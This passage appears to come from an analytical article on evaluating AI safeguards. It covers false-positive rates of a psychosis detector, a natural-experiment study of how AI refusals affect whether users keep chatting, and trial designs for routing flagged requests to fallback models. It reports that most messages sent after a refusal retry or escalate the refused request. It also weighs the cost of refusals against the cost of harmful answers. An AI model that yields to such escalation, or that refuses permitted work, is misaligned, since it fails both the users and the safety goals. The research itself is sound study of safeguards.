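These accuracy figures are hypothetical. Specificity would have to reach about 99.99% for half the psychosis flags to be correct. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a detector, because one that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% of messages correctly.

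A second detector could check the flagged messages. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, about half the messages flagged by both would be true cases. But both might well flag a novelist's dialogue for a character with delusions, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

A 1% hit rate may be good enough if each true case gains about a hundred times as much as each false one loses. Routing may meet that condition, because a slower answer from a more careful model does little harm. OpenAI also planned to notify parents when its system detects acute distress in a teenager, and a false alarm to parents could do much more damage.

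The prevalence figures are also uncertain because these messages are so rare. The detector in this example flags 1.01% of messages when the true share is 0.01%. Anyone estimating prevalence from its flags would need to know the false-positive rate very precisely or have people check a sample. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

### Chance refusals as a natural experiment

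Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a safeguard from companies' logs, without a planned experiment. Kireyev (2026) used such logs in *RAW* (Refusal Aversion in the Wild) to measure how often users leave after a refusal. The method relies on the randomness in models' answers, which Larsen also observed. If two users send nearly the same prompt and the model happens to refuse only one of them, any difference in what they do next may be due to the refusal.

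Kireyev applied this to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The analysis covered prompts with at least a slight risk score from a moderation system. A language model labelled whether each first answer was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message.

Kireyev described each prompt by its risk score and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content. One analysis compared refused prompts with similar answered ones. The main analysis used AIPW, described earlier, with an estimated chance of refusal for each prompt. It estimates the average effect of refusal on the conversations that the model refused.

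Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal significantly lowered the chance of another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. This split doesn't show that the effect differs between the two groups. On risky prompts, for example, GPT-4o-mini's non-significant drop of 4.9 points was larger than GPT-4o's significant drop of 2.9.

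The adjustment made a large difference for some models. In the raw data, users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model answers, so part of the raw gap reflects that tendency rather than the refusal.

The main assumption is that, given the embedding and risk score, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the user's next step. This is convincing for identical prompts, such as Kireyev's example of a request for a violent gangster speech that the same model refused once and answered once. But exact matches are a small part of the data. For Vicuna-13b, the matching produced only 61 pairs from 537 refusals, and one pair matched a prompt about cursing at neighbours with one about destroying someone's house.

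The main estimates therefore depend heavily on statistical adjustment as well as luck. The analyses mostly agreed, which is reassuring, but they all make the same main assumption. Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal.

The analysis has other limits. It covers only English, and both collections come from platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. The LMSYS data don't identify users or record the randomness settings they chose. Two automated judges agreed on whether a response was a refusal in 89% of cases. On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the penalty was also larger for short refusals (16.6 points) than for long ones (9.6 points).

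The outcome measures whether users leave, not whether they are safer. The safeguard may have worked if someone stops writing after the model refuses to explain how to make a poison, but it may have failed seriously if someone in crisis stops writing. It is just as hard to interpret a user who keeps writing. On GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points, though the estimate was very uncertain. Of the non-empty messages after a refusal, 78% retried or escalated the refused request.

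### Randomising among flagged requests

Kireyev's method can't easily measure the effect of a fallback like Fable 5's. A classifier usually gives the same text the same label, so chance rarely sends one copy of a request to Fable 5 and another to Opus. If every flagged request goes to Opus, the logs contain no Fable 5 answers to compare with Opus's. Kireyev had a milder version of this problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts so predictably that the method could not give a precise estimate.

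Other comparisons in the logs are weaker. Fable users can turn off automatic switching, but those who do probably differ from the rest. The new biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps before some cloud platforms, but the customers on those platforms differ too. Comparing requests that score just above and just below the classifier's threshold would be fairer, because those requests are more alike, but it would show the effect only for borderline cases.

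The direct solution is to randomise some flagged requests between the usual model and the fallback. In principle this wouldn't take long. Suppose the usual model responds badly to 40% of true cases of psychosis or mania, the fallback responds badly to 10%, and neither fails on false alarms. With the 1% hit rate above, a trial would need about 9,000 flagged messages from different people. The detector would find that many among fewer than a million messages.

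The ethical objection is more serious. Kireyev points out that testing a refusal policy this way means deliberately answering risky requests that the company would otherwise refuse. With Fable 5, that could mean helping someone build a biological weapon. With ChatGPT, it could mean giving people in distress a model that OpenAI already considers less suitable, probably without their knowledge. Doctors usually justify randomisation by uncertainty about which treatment is better and by the patient's consent. A company that has announced one model is safer for people in distress can't easily claim that uncertainty.

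The objection is much weaker for requests in the safety margin, which the company believes are harmless. When Anthropic plans to narrow a classifier anyway, it could choose at random which users get the new version first. OpenAI could compare two models that clinicians consider acceptable and provide crisis information with either one. It could ask users for consent beforehand, when they are not in distress.

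A company can run saved copies of the most dangerous requests through both models and show the answers only to reviewers. This would measure how much harmful help each model gives, but it wouldn't show whether a user who is refused gives up, rewords the request or goes to another company's model.
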